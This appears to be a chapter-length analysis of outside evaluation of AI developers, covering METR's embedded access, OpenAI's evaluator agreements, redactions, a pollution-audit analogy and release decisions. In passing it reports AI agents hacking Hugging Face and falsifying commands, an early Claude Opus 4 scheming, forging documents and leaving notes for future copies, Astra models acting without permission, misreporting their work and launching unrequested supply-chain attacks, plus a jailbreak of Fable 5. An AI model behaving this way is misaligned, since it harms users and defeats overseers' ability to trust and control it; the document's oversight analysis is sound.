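METR first tried the idea at Anthropic in March 2026. One employee spent three weeks testing part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several weaknesses the company hadn't known about.

The second assessment was an investigation at OpenAI after the attack. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research planned to spend two days there, but OpenAI invited them back twice, partly to fill gaps in the data, and they spent six days on site between 29 July and 16 August. They received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and reasoning and a copy of the main message board, and they spoke in some depth with nine researchers. A tester with only API access could not have reconstructed how the agents organised themselves.

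Even so, there was a lot they could not examine:

- OpenAI had locked away the main model, so they couldn't run it.
- They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data.
- The agreed scope left out the earlier incidents in training and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.
- It also left out how the behaviour had arisen, how well the safeguards had worked and whether OpenAI's planned repairs would be enough.

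Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI limited the inquiry to 7–13 July. METR gives the start date as 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts it read are from 7 July or later, so the difference hardly matters.

The evaluators also had far more material than three people could read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. They found that it made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They saw no sign that it had lied to them but couldn't rule it out. Agents had also falsified commands in about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as small experiments.

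The result is good evidence of what the agents did over about six days, but much weaker evidence of why OpenAI's training produced agents that would do it. Preventing another attack depends more on knowing why. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has called for investigations that trace misbehaviour back to the training that encouraged it, and acknowledges that these could take weeks or months.

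### Inspectors in banks and nuclear plants

Permanent inspectors are normal in some other industries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two at every nuclear plant. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has a continuous presence inside those with more than $500 billion in assets. Charnock and colleagues use these precedents to show that companies can tolerate outsiders on their premises.

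Evaluators have even more reason to stay at an AI developer than at a reactor, because a reactor changes little from year to year, while a developer constantly changes its models and what its agents are allowed to do. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks.

The big difference is that inspectors at a bank or a nuclear plant work for a government agency that has a legal right to be there and can order changes. AI evaluators, including the standing team that Anthropic has since let in, have access only with the company's permission and can't order changes.

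A permanent inspector doesn't always prevent trouble either. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant discovered that leaking acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid, even though resident inspectors had been at the plant throughout the years of corrosion. The OCC had examiners inside Wells Fargo while employees there opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. It found in 2017 that it had known of 700 internal complaints by early 2010 and hadn't followed them up properly. In both cases, as at OpenAI in May and June, the signs were available to people who could have raised the alarm. Better access helps only if somebody has the time and authority to investigate what they find.

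### Cost, secrecy and small teams

The OpenAI investigation used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free. That is about $22,000 per evaluator per day on site, not counting the time OpenAI's researchers spent answering questions. A permanent team would also need offices, laptops and supervision, but this would burden a frontier developer less than another delay to its training. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard contracts and a single contact person at each company to reduce the work involved. They expect the benefits to substantially outweigh the costs, which is plausible, but two short assessments are too few to measure either.

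Secrecy is a harder problem, because evaluators who work in the building may overhear plans for the next model or see training methods unrelated to their review. A company can give them its own laptops, keep them away from unrelated teams and check what they take home. It can also bar them from joining a competitor for a time. US law similarly makes some senior bank examiners wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. With strong enough restrictions, evaluators may be less of a risk than the company's own engineers, who can sometimes move straight to a rival.

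Developers may also worry that a court could make them hand over what evaluators write. After Capital One's data breach, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over its security consultant's report. Charnock and colleagues answer that developers will mostly have to accept this risk, since the purpose of an assessment is to find problems. That is reasonable, but while assessments remain voluntary, a careless company can avoid the legal risk by not inviting evaluators, which gives it an advantage over careful ones. Requiring assessments by law would remove that advantage.

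The shortage of evaluators may be the most serious limit. A single evaluator at Anthropic covered only part of one monitoring system in three weeks. Several organisations could share the work, and steady demand should draw more people in, but Brundage and colleagues warn that the field has to grow quickly without lowering its standards. Until it does, evaluators who move into developers' offices may have to give up some of their testing before release. That is probably a good trade when the danger is a model acting on its own. But reviews before release still come in time to address jailbreaks and other misuse by customers, and the move would take people away from them.

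## Who controls what reviewers see and publish

Evaluators who work in a developer's offices can learn far more than testers with a week of API access, but they need the developer's permission to be there. The developer can also influence the review by choosing who does it, paying for it, and limiting what the reviewers see and publish.

### The four levers

A developer that chooses its own evaluators can bias the result even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose five evaluators would put the chance of a serious fault in a model at 2%, 5%, 8%, 12% and 20% (invented figures), which averages about 9%. A developer that knows how they tend to judge risk can invite only the one who would say 2%, and the public then reads a sincere report that puts the risk at less than a quarter of the average. Experts worry about independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers, according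 to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

An evaluator that depends on a developer's fees has a reason not to upset that developer. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments and relies on donations. But developers give it access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so a developer could still harm METR's work by withdrawing them.

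Limits on access are harder for outsiders to notice. If a company has five systems for monitoring its agents and shows an evaluator three, the evaluator can write an accurate report on those three and never learn about the others.

A developer can also insist on approving a report before publication, or on redacting parts of it. Reuters reported in October 2026, in coverage carried by CNA, that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers published because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The same fact can be valuable intellectual property and evidence of risk. For example, a new training method might make a model much more capable but also make its reasoning harder to read, and a reviewer would have to describe the method to explain the danger.

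A developer that gives up its veto still has some influence over publication, because it decides whom to invite next time.

### What the two companies agreed to

On 14 October 2026, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and disclose redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced a three-tier scheme the next day. OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Some terms are not specified in news reports and are marked here with a dash.

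| Agreement | Staff | Duration | Access | Redaction | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | — | One narrow investigation | Material for that investigation | Anthropic approves the whole text | Yes |
| Anthropic, second tier | — | — | More information than the first tier | Yes, but evaluators can object publicly | No |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | 6 | — | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Narrow categories; METR can object publicly | No |
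| OpenAI and Apollo Research | 6 | Four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion | Not over a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
| OpenAI and METR | — | Two assessments, one of them only preliminarily agreed | Versions of a model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, with test and monitoring records | — | — |
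| OpenAI and Goodfire | — | — | The internal workings of models in training | — | — |
| OpenAI and Transluce | — | — | OpenAI's own alignment tests | — | — |

METR has the best terms. Its six staff have Anthropic laptops and office space, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture (a model's basic design). Not seeing the architecture could matter a great deal if a future design makes models harder to monitor.

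No other evaluator has this access at Anthropic yet. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs permission to publish. Anthropic says that after this review it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and is in talks with Hugging Face.

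At OpenAI, Apollo will examine whether a model could covertly work against its developer. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026), lists the four claims Apollo will assess: that training didn't reward subversion, that strong tests don't provoke it, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may withhold some material for security or technical reasons, or to protect its intellectual property.

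Apollo also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring program was switched off for a weekend. Apollo can report this if it finds the gap in the logs. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can only tell readers that OpenAI declined and how this limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from unverified rumors, but it works poorly for failures that leave no record.

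METR's first job at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can set its own priorities, but only within a single training run. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Transluce will look for gaps in the tests OpenAI uses after a model's main training.

Goodfire's role is different because its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use it to fix problems during training. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. It may make models safer, but the public will learn less from it than from an assessment written for outsiders. Mowshowitz also cites a report in The Information, a technology publication, that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An evaluator that refuses that much money is probably not too eager to please OpenAI,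 but a possible purchase still makes the relationship between them awkward.

### Altman's pledge

In September, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Many AI safety researchers say the November agreements fall far short of this, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that each assessor has a very narrow scope and that only two of the four seem allowed to talk to employees. None of the four can read the company's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work.

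Even Apollo may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it has to tell OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Employees who know something embarrassing to OpenAI are unlikely to come forward under those terms.

OpenAI responds that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. A spokesperson added that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and have a way to get an official statement on things they learn informally. OpenAI's announcement presented the programme as support for its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz notes that the announcement didn't mention Altman's earlier pledge, and thinks the company is probably backing away from that pledge. He still welcomes the agreements because the partners are credible and nobody forced OpenAI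 to sign.

The critics seem right about the wording of the pledge. An employee who needed permission to talk to most colleagues and couldn't read their messages would not have ordinary employee access. But the access OpenAI has given is still much deeper than most outside testers get, and OpenAI calls this a first phase, so whether Altman has broken his promise depends partly on what comes next. Apollo's four-month limit gives OpenAI an early chance to offer better terms.

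### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the end of September, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times, says the company suspected them of leaking information about its model designs to an outside safety researcher. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages on the app Signal. A week later, OpenAI called them to separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them.

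OpenAI says its investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders claimed that the breach went beyond what the researchers had described in public. The leaders also said they had never dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. They gave no further details because, they said, employment matters are private.

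The researchers dispute this. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He says the company told him orally that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. In an open letter reported in Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the three wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

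All three had warned colleagues about new model designs that might speed up capability gains while making models harder to understand or control. Korbak believes he lost his job because of these warnings.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which account is right. The company may have evidence it can't publish without revealing the information it wants to protect. Both accounts may also be partly true, if the researchers broke a rule while doing what they thought their jobs required. Disappearing messages don't settle the question, since security-conscious people use them routinely.

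The effect on other employees doesn't depend much on who is right. If they don't know what the three did wrong, their safest course is to tell reviewers as little as possible. The list of approved contacts might help a little, because people on it know they are allowed to talk. Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI hasn't pulled back entirely, since METR is among the November assessors. But OpenAI decides who may talk to Apollo, and METR said in October that OpenAI had redacted some of its findings from an earlier pilot.

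### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the clearest example of what an evaluator can achieve when the developer has invited it. In these reports, Anthropic makes its case about how dangerous its models are and whether its safeguards are enough.

In October 2025 METR reviewed a pilot report on sabotage, the risk that Claude Opus 4 might secretly undermine the people using it. Anthropic supplied internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR broadly agreed that the risk was very low, but acknowledged that its methods would not have been robust against a developer trying to game the review. In March 2026 METR also reviewed the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6.

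The review of May 2026 was much more critical. It covered a different risk, that AI might speed up AI research so much that capabilities outran safety work. METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about this risk. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used a model, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. People are also bad at estimating how much AI speeds up their work. In METR's 2025 experiment, experienced programmers using that spring's AI tools believed they had worked about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower.

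METR also criticised the argument for overlooking that AI might speed up research substantially before it could do all of it. The February report depended on internal tests and monitoring that Anthropic hadn't published. METR says in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it had seen some of this material through other work, but didn't review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

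In the public version of its next report, in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR got to read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

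METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also found that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

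"Not yet by a factor of 2" is consistent with 1.97, but most readers would have assumed a number further below 2, and hardly any would have guessed that Anthropic thought the factor might already have exceeded 2. Only someone with both versions could have noticed the difference. This is a strong argument for giving reviewers access to unredacted documents, even if they can't publish most of what they read.

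### How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research

On the same day, METR published the assessment behind its estimate that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks had about doubled. METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic provided test results for released and unreleased models, data on training compute and staffing, and surveys of employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers also interviewed about 15 employees. The researchers did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or to the unreleased models.

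The main estimate uses an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number for each model. METR estimated that this number rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This means Anthropic made roughly as much progress in one year as it previously would have in two.

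The interval covers only part of the uncertainty. Overall, METR judged that the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. The index may exaggerate real progress because it favours tasks that are easy to check. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports some disagreement within METR's team.

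METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but stressed that this figure was very uncertain. On a simple reading, Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before even without extra help from AI. Anthropic's researchers mostly use models as assistants, but METR saw signs that models working entirely on their own would soon play a larger part.

Employees gave far higher figures. In informal Slack polls in October, users of the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because respondents had put little thought into their answers and because a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees do. An engineer who writes code 12 times as fast may still wait a week for a training run to finish.

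METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. But it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment and was not confident of this conclusion, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment says that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the redacted material included the analysis of bottlenecks. METR was allowed to say that there were redactions and whether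 its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but it couldn't describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing what they concealed.

Anthropic told METR that the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of its safety work, repeated this publicly. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". In the full statement, which ETV Bharat published, he also promised that Anthropic would soon release its own analysis.

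This is a good reason for at least some of the material. Anyone worried about racing should want methods for speeding up AI research to stay secret. But Anthropic has the same commercial interest in hiding such methods whether or not they are dangerous, so outsiders can't tell which motive decided a particular redaction. Anthropic did let METR publish a conclusion that was awkward for the company, weeks after its chief executive had called for a slowdown. That is some evidence that it didn't use redaction to hide bad news, though investors considering its shares that month may have seen rapid progress as good news.

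McCandlish said the November assessment had begun well before the embedded programme and was separate from it, so it does not test the terms that Anthropic announced in October. Anthropic could remove anything non-public from this assessment, but it has promised to redact only narrow categories from the reports of METR's embedded team. It will be much easier to judge that promise once the team publishes a report on something Anthropic would prefer to withhold.

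### What pollution auditors in Gujarat reported

After METR criticised Anthropic in May, Anthropic still gave it more access. So an evaluator can be independent even when the developer chooses it. But this example covers only one evaluator and one developer. An industry with far more auditors provides better evidence of how they usually behave.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required factories with a high potential for pollution to have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year. Each factory chose its auditor and paid the fee. Working with the state's pollution regulator, the economists split 473 factories at random into two groups of about equal size and left the rules as they were for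 one group. For the other group they made four changes:

1. They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
3. Other technicians went back to some of the factories and repeated the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their measurements were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust from their chimneys, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell suspiciously just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Auditors who worked in both groups reported more honestly when the factory wasn't their customer. The factories then cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the typical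 spread between factories, and the worst polluters accounted for most of the fall.

The experiment is strong evidence against letting companies both choose and pay the people who check them. The economists made the changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Licensing alone is evidently not enough, because the regulator had approved the auditors who misreported.

Parts of the scheme would be hard to copy in AI. Gujarat had enough auditors to assign them at random, while only a handful of organisations can assess a frontier model. A second technician can check a particulate measurement, but two honest evaluators can disagree about whether a model is scheming. The factories also had reason to fear an honest report because the regulator could punish them. METR already refuses payment, so its reviewers don't face the most obvious temptation that Gujarat's auditors faced.

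A practical version would have developers pay into a common fund, perhaps in proportion to their spending on training. A government body or an independent board would use the fund to hire evaluators, assign them to companies and rotate them every year or two. Evaluators would then no longer need a particular company's goodwill to get their next job. The same body would also have to control computing credits and access, or developers could keep using those to reward the evaluators they liked. Developers could still object to an evaluator with a conflict of interest, such as one negotiating to sell itself to a rival.

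### What a reader can check

Repeat measurements were how the economists caught the false readings in Gujarat. Someone who reads a redacted AI review at home can repeat very little of it. METR's November assessment is a good example, because its claims differ so much in how far outsiders can test them:

| METR's claim | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's progress since October 2025 is about 1.9 times as fast as before | Calculate a figure from released models now; test the unreleased ones if Anthropic ever sells them |
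| Faster growth in computing power isn't the cause | Make rough estimates from data centres and chips, but not see how much went into each model |
| AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration | Very little; the evidence is internal |
| No clear bottleneck will stop progress in the next 12 months | Wait and see |
| Anthropic's August report understated the acceleration | Read the public version, and rely on METR's account of the private one |

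Calculations from released models can also mislead. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7-fold. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, so the public can't see the evidence that most favours METR's conclusion.

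Readers can check whether a review is candid about its limits. METR states who could redact, how much was removed and which conclusions depend on the removed material. A report that doesn't mention redactions is harder to interpret, because the developer may have removed nothing or may have forbidden the evaluator to disclose the redactions. Readers can also compare successive reviews. METR's objections in May to Anthropic's staff survey make it easier to believe that METR didn't simply accept the employees' claims in October.

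But readers can't tell from the published text whether the hidden evidence supports the conclusion. METR says that much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Another expert might have arrived at 1.3 or 3 from the same documents. Readers also can't know what Anthropic never showed METR, and METR may not know much more about that than they do.

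A second team with the same access could check the reasoning, as the technicians did for the auditors in Gujarat. It could work for a government or another evaluator and publish only whether it agreed. Redactions could also expire. If rivals are only a few months behind, a method that gives Anthropic an advantage in November 2026 may be common knowledge a year later, and the company could then release the evidence without helping anyone catch up. That would be too late to influence a decision about those models, but evaluators and developers would know that somebody would eventually check their work.

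## Do review findings change release decisions?

In the United States, a reviewer can have full access to a model and complete freedom to publish but no say over its release. The developer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025).

A finding can still change a release, either because the developer learns of a fault it had missed or because it feels pressure to act on one it knew about and would have tolerated. To tell whether a review made a difference, one has to guess what the developer would have done without it. The last column of the table below gives such a guess for ten cases.

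| What followed | Case | Who found the problem | Would the developer have acted anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | Early version of Claude Opus 4, spring 2025 | Apollo Research and Anthropic | Yes |
| Repair | ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | CAISI | Yes, if it had found the fault in time |
| Repair | ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, 2025 | UK AISI | Yes, for the faults it found itself |
| Repair | GPT-6.2 Astra, autumn 2026 | SecureBio | Perhaps |
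| Suspension | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Amazon researchers | Almost certainly not |
| Restriction | GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability, August 2026 | OpenAI | It acted on its own tests |
| Delay or cancellation | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI | It acted on its own tests |
| Cancellation | ChatGPT's "adult mode", March 2026 | OpenAI's staff and advisers | Probably |
| No change before release | GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Some of OpenAI's testers | It released the update |
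| No visible change | GPT-6 Astra's unrequested attacks, September 2026 | UK AISI | It released the model |

### Faults that developers repaired

In spring 2025, Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to deploy it to customers or internally. The model schemed and deceived at high rates when deception helped it towards a goal. In some runs it forged legal documents or left hidden notes for later copies of itself, though Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice. Anthropic launched a later version on 22 May and published Apollo's advice in the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release.

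Of all the published advice from outside reviewers, Apollo's comes closest to a veto. But Anthropic wrote that Apollo's results largely matched what its own staff had seen. That early version followed harmful instructions far too readily, partly because Anthropic had accidentally left out a training dataset. Anthropic corrected this and concluded from its own tests that the most serious problems were gone. The company was very unlikely to sell a model with such an obvious fault, so Apollo's advice probably changed little.

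Anthropic's internal tests had more effect on the launch. The company couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help novices make biological weapons, so it released the model under a stricter set of safeguards called ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* points out that Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define the next level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. At launch it had published broad thresholds for ASL-4 but not the promised detailed warning tests. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated. Keeping the promise might have delayed the launch, but Anthropic had already revised it, and it later revised its pledge to pause too.

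CAISI made a more useful discovery that year when it found two security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI said it repaired them within one business day. Any company would fix such weaknesses once it knew about them, so the benefit of the review was that CAISI found them before a criminal did. However, OpenAI had already released the product, so the findings didn't affect the launch decision.

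UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the safeguards that keep ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. OpenAI said it responded by making engineering fixes, changing how it enforces its rules, and training its filters further. OpenAI would probably have found some of these weaknesses itself, but specialists who spend months attacking safeguards find more than a company's own staff can.

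The case with the clearest dates is OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, described in SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio received the model on 26 October 2026. In one test, an AI agent tries to evade the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. With OpenAI's separate biology filters switched off, earlier models had refused every such request, but Astra refused only 2.1%. SecureBio reported the problem on 30 October and a week later received an updated version that refused them all. It delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model four days later.

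OpenAI may have been working on this already. In its safety report, which thezvi quotes, OpenAI says it adjusted refusals after noticing that the models had become easier to jailbreak. Ordinary customers would also have met the filters first, and with filters on, every version refused every request. But OpenAI may turn the filters off for trusted users, and others may get past them. The model's own refusals are then the next defence, so SecureBio's report probably made the released product somewhat safer.

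SecureBio also found that the model correctly answered about 61% of a set of difficult virology questions, compared with 21.6% for experts. OpenAI still released the model, as its rules allowed. It rates the model "High" for biological and chemical capability, a rating that calls for safeguards rather than a halt.

### Why Claude Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered it to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

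The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. So outsiders played a decisive part, but not through a formal review. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said at the time that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern.

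Without the order, Anthropic would probably have trained a filter to block the technique and left the model on sale. Anthropic argues that the technique enabled only routine defensive work. In its tests, weaker models such as GPT-5.5 found the same flaws, and even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but anyone with Amazon's report could check these results by running the same prompts on the other models.

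After the suspension, CAISI researchers tested Fable's original safeguards and the new filter and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that's right, the suspension seems out of proportion to the fault. The new filter blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags harmless programming requests more often. Users had already complained that Fable was too restrictive, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

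The US government can therefore take a frontier model off the market within hours, a power it doesn't have under any of its voluntary testing schemes. But nobody had agreed in advance how serious a jailbreak must be to justify using that power. Anthropic has since proposed rating jailbreaks on four points:

- how much the attacker gains over tools that are already available
- how many kinds of attack the jailbreak works for
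- how little effort and skill it takes to use
- how easily other people could find it

The Amazon technique would score low on the first two points if Anthropic's tests are right. The companies drafting the scale are the ones it would affect, so a government would want its own experts to check the scores. Still, an agreed scale would let officials publish a reason for their decision and let developers know in advance which faults might block a launch.

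Anthropic has also promised designated government partners early access to its most capable models and their safeguards. Testers might then find a weakness like this one before launch, when fixing it wouldn't take a product away from customers.

### What OpenAI held back

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but dropped the plan on 28 September because of its own researchers' concerns. The model gave up less often on difficult tasks, but it sometimes carried on without asking the user's permission or used outside tools when that was unsafe, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. It was also less accurate in describing what it had done.

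*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety tests. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, press coverage of the release decision didn't identify the tests.

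No outside reviewer is known to have influenced the decision, but other pressures could have. OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models the week before, and technology executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. OpenAI could also delay more easily because GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month. These circumstances don't show that the safety concerns were a pretext, but they make the decision weak evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model it badly needed to sell.

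Newspapers described GPT-6.1 Astra as shelved or scrapped. In November OpenAI called the decision a delay to allow more time to meet its safety criteria, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported that OpenAI had said it would look for the cause of the problems and keep refining the underlying model. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, 50 days after the decision.

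OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. Inaccurate reports had also been one of the complaints about GPT-6.1 Astra. That earlier finding delayed a release, but seven weeks later OpenAI sold a model with a similar fault, which it disclosed.

OpenAI's internal tests also slowed GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level for hacking, and it stopped internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules. It released the model on 3 September with restricted cyber functions. Anthropic had already restricted Mythos because of cyber concerns, although Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that Astra might be the first public case of a developer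 slowing a model specifically for that reason. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had probably lost much of a several-month lead by holding Mythos back from February to June, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

A clearer cancellation came in March 2026, when OpenAI shelved a planned erotic mode for ChatGPT. Advisers had warned that it could become a "suicide coach", according to *OpenAI shelves ChatGPT adult mode, pivoting away from consumer gambles* (2026). The age checks also made too many mistakes, and the company was shifting from consumer experiments to business customers. OpenAI would probably have dropped the feature even without the warning, and a chatbot feature is much easier to give up than a new flagship model.

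### When the launch went ahead

Some of OpenAI's own testers thought an April 2025 update to GPT-4o felt slightly wrong. OpenAI released it anyway because its formal tests and a trial with users had gone well. The updated model agreed with almost anything users told it, including some who seemed to be in mental distress, and the company withdrew the update within days. It later admitted it had made the wrong decision. The case suggests that companies give little weight to an expert's unease when test scores are good and a launch date is set, even when the expert is an employee.

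UK AISI's findings on GPT-6 Astra didn't visibly affect its release either. The institute tested the model in simulations with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack, which reaches its victim through software the victim relies on. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

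UK AISI published this on 28 September, after the release, but OpenAI probably knew at least part of it sooner. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on release day, has a section on the institute's alignment tests. OpenAI still described Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised limits. Both findings could be right, because the tests used different tasks, and the cyber filters would block some of these attacks in the version most customers use.

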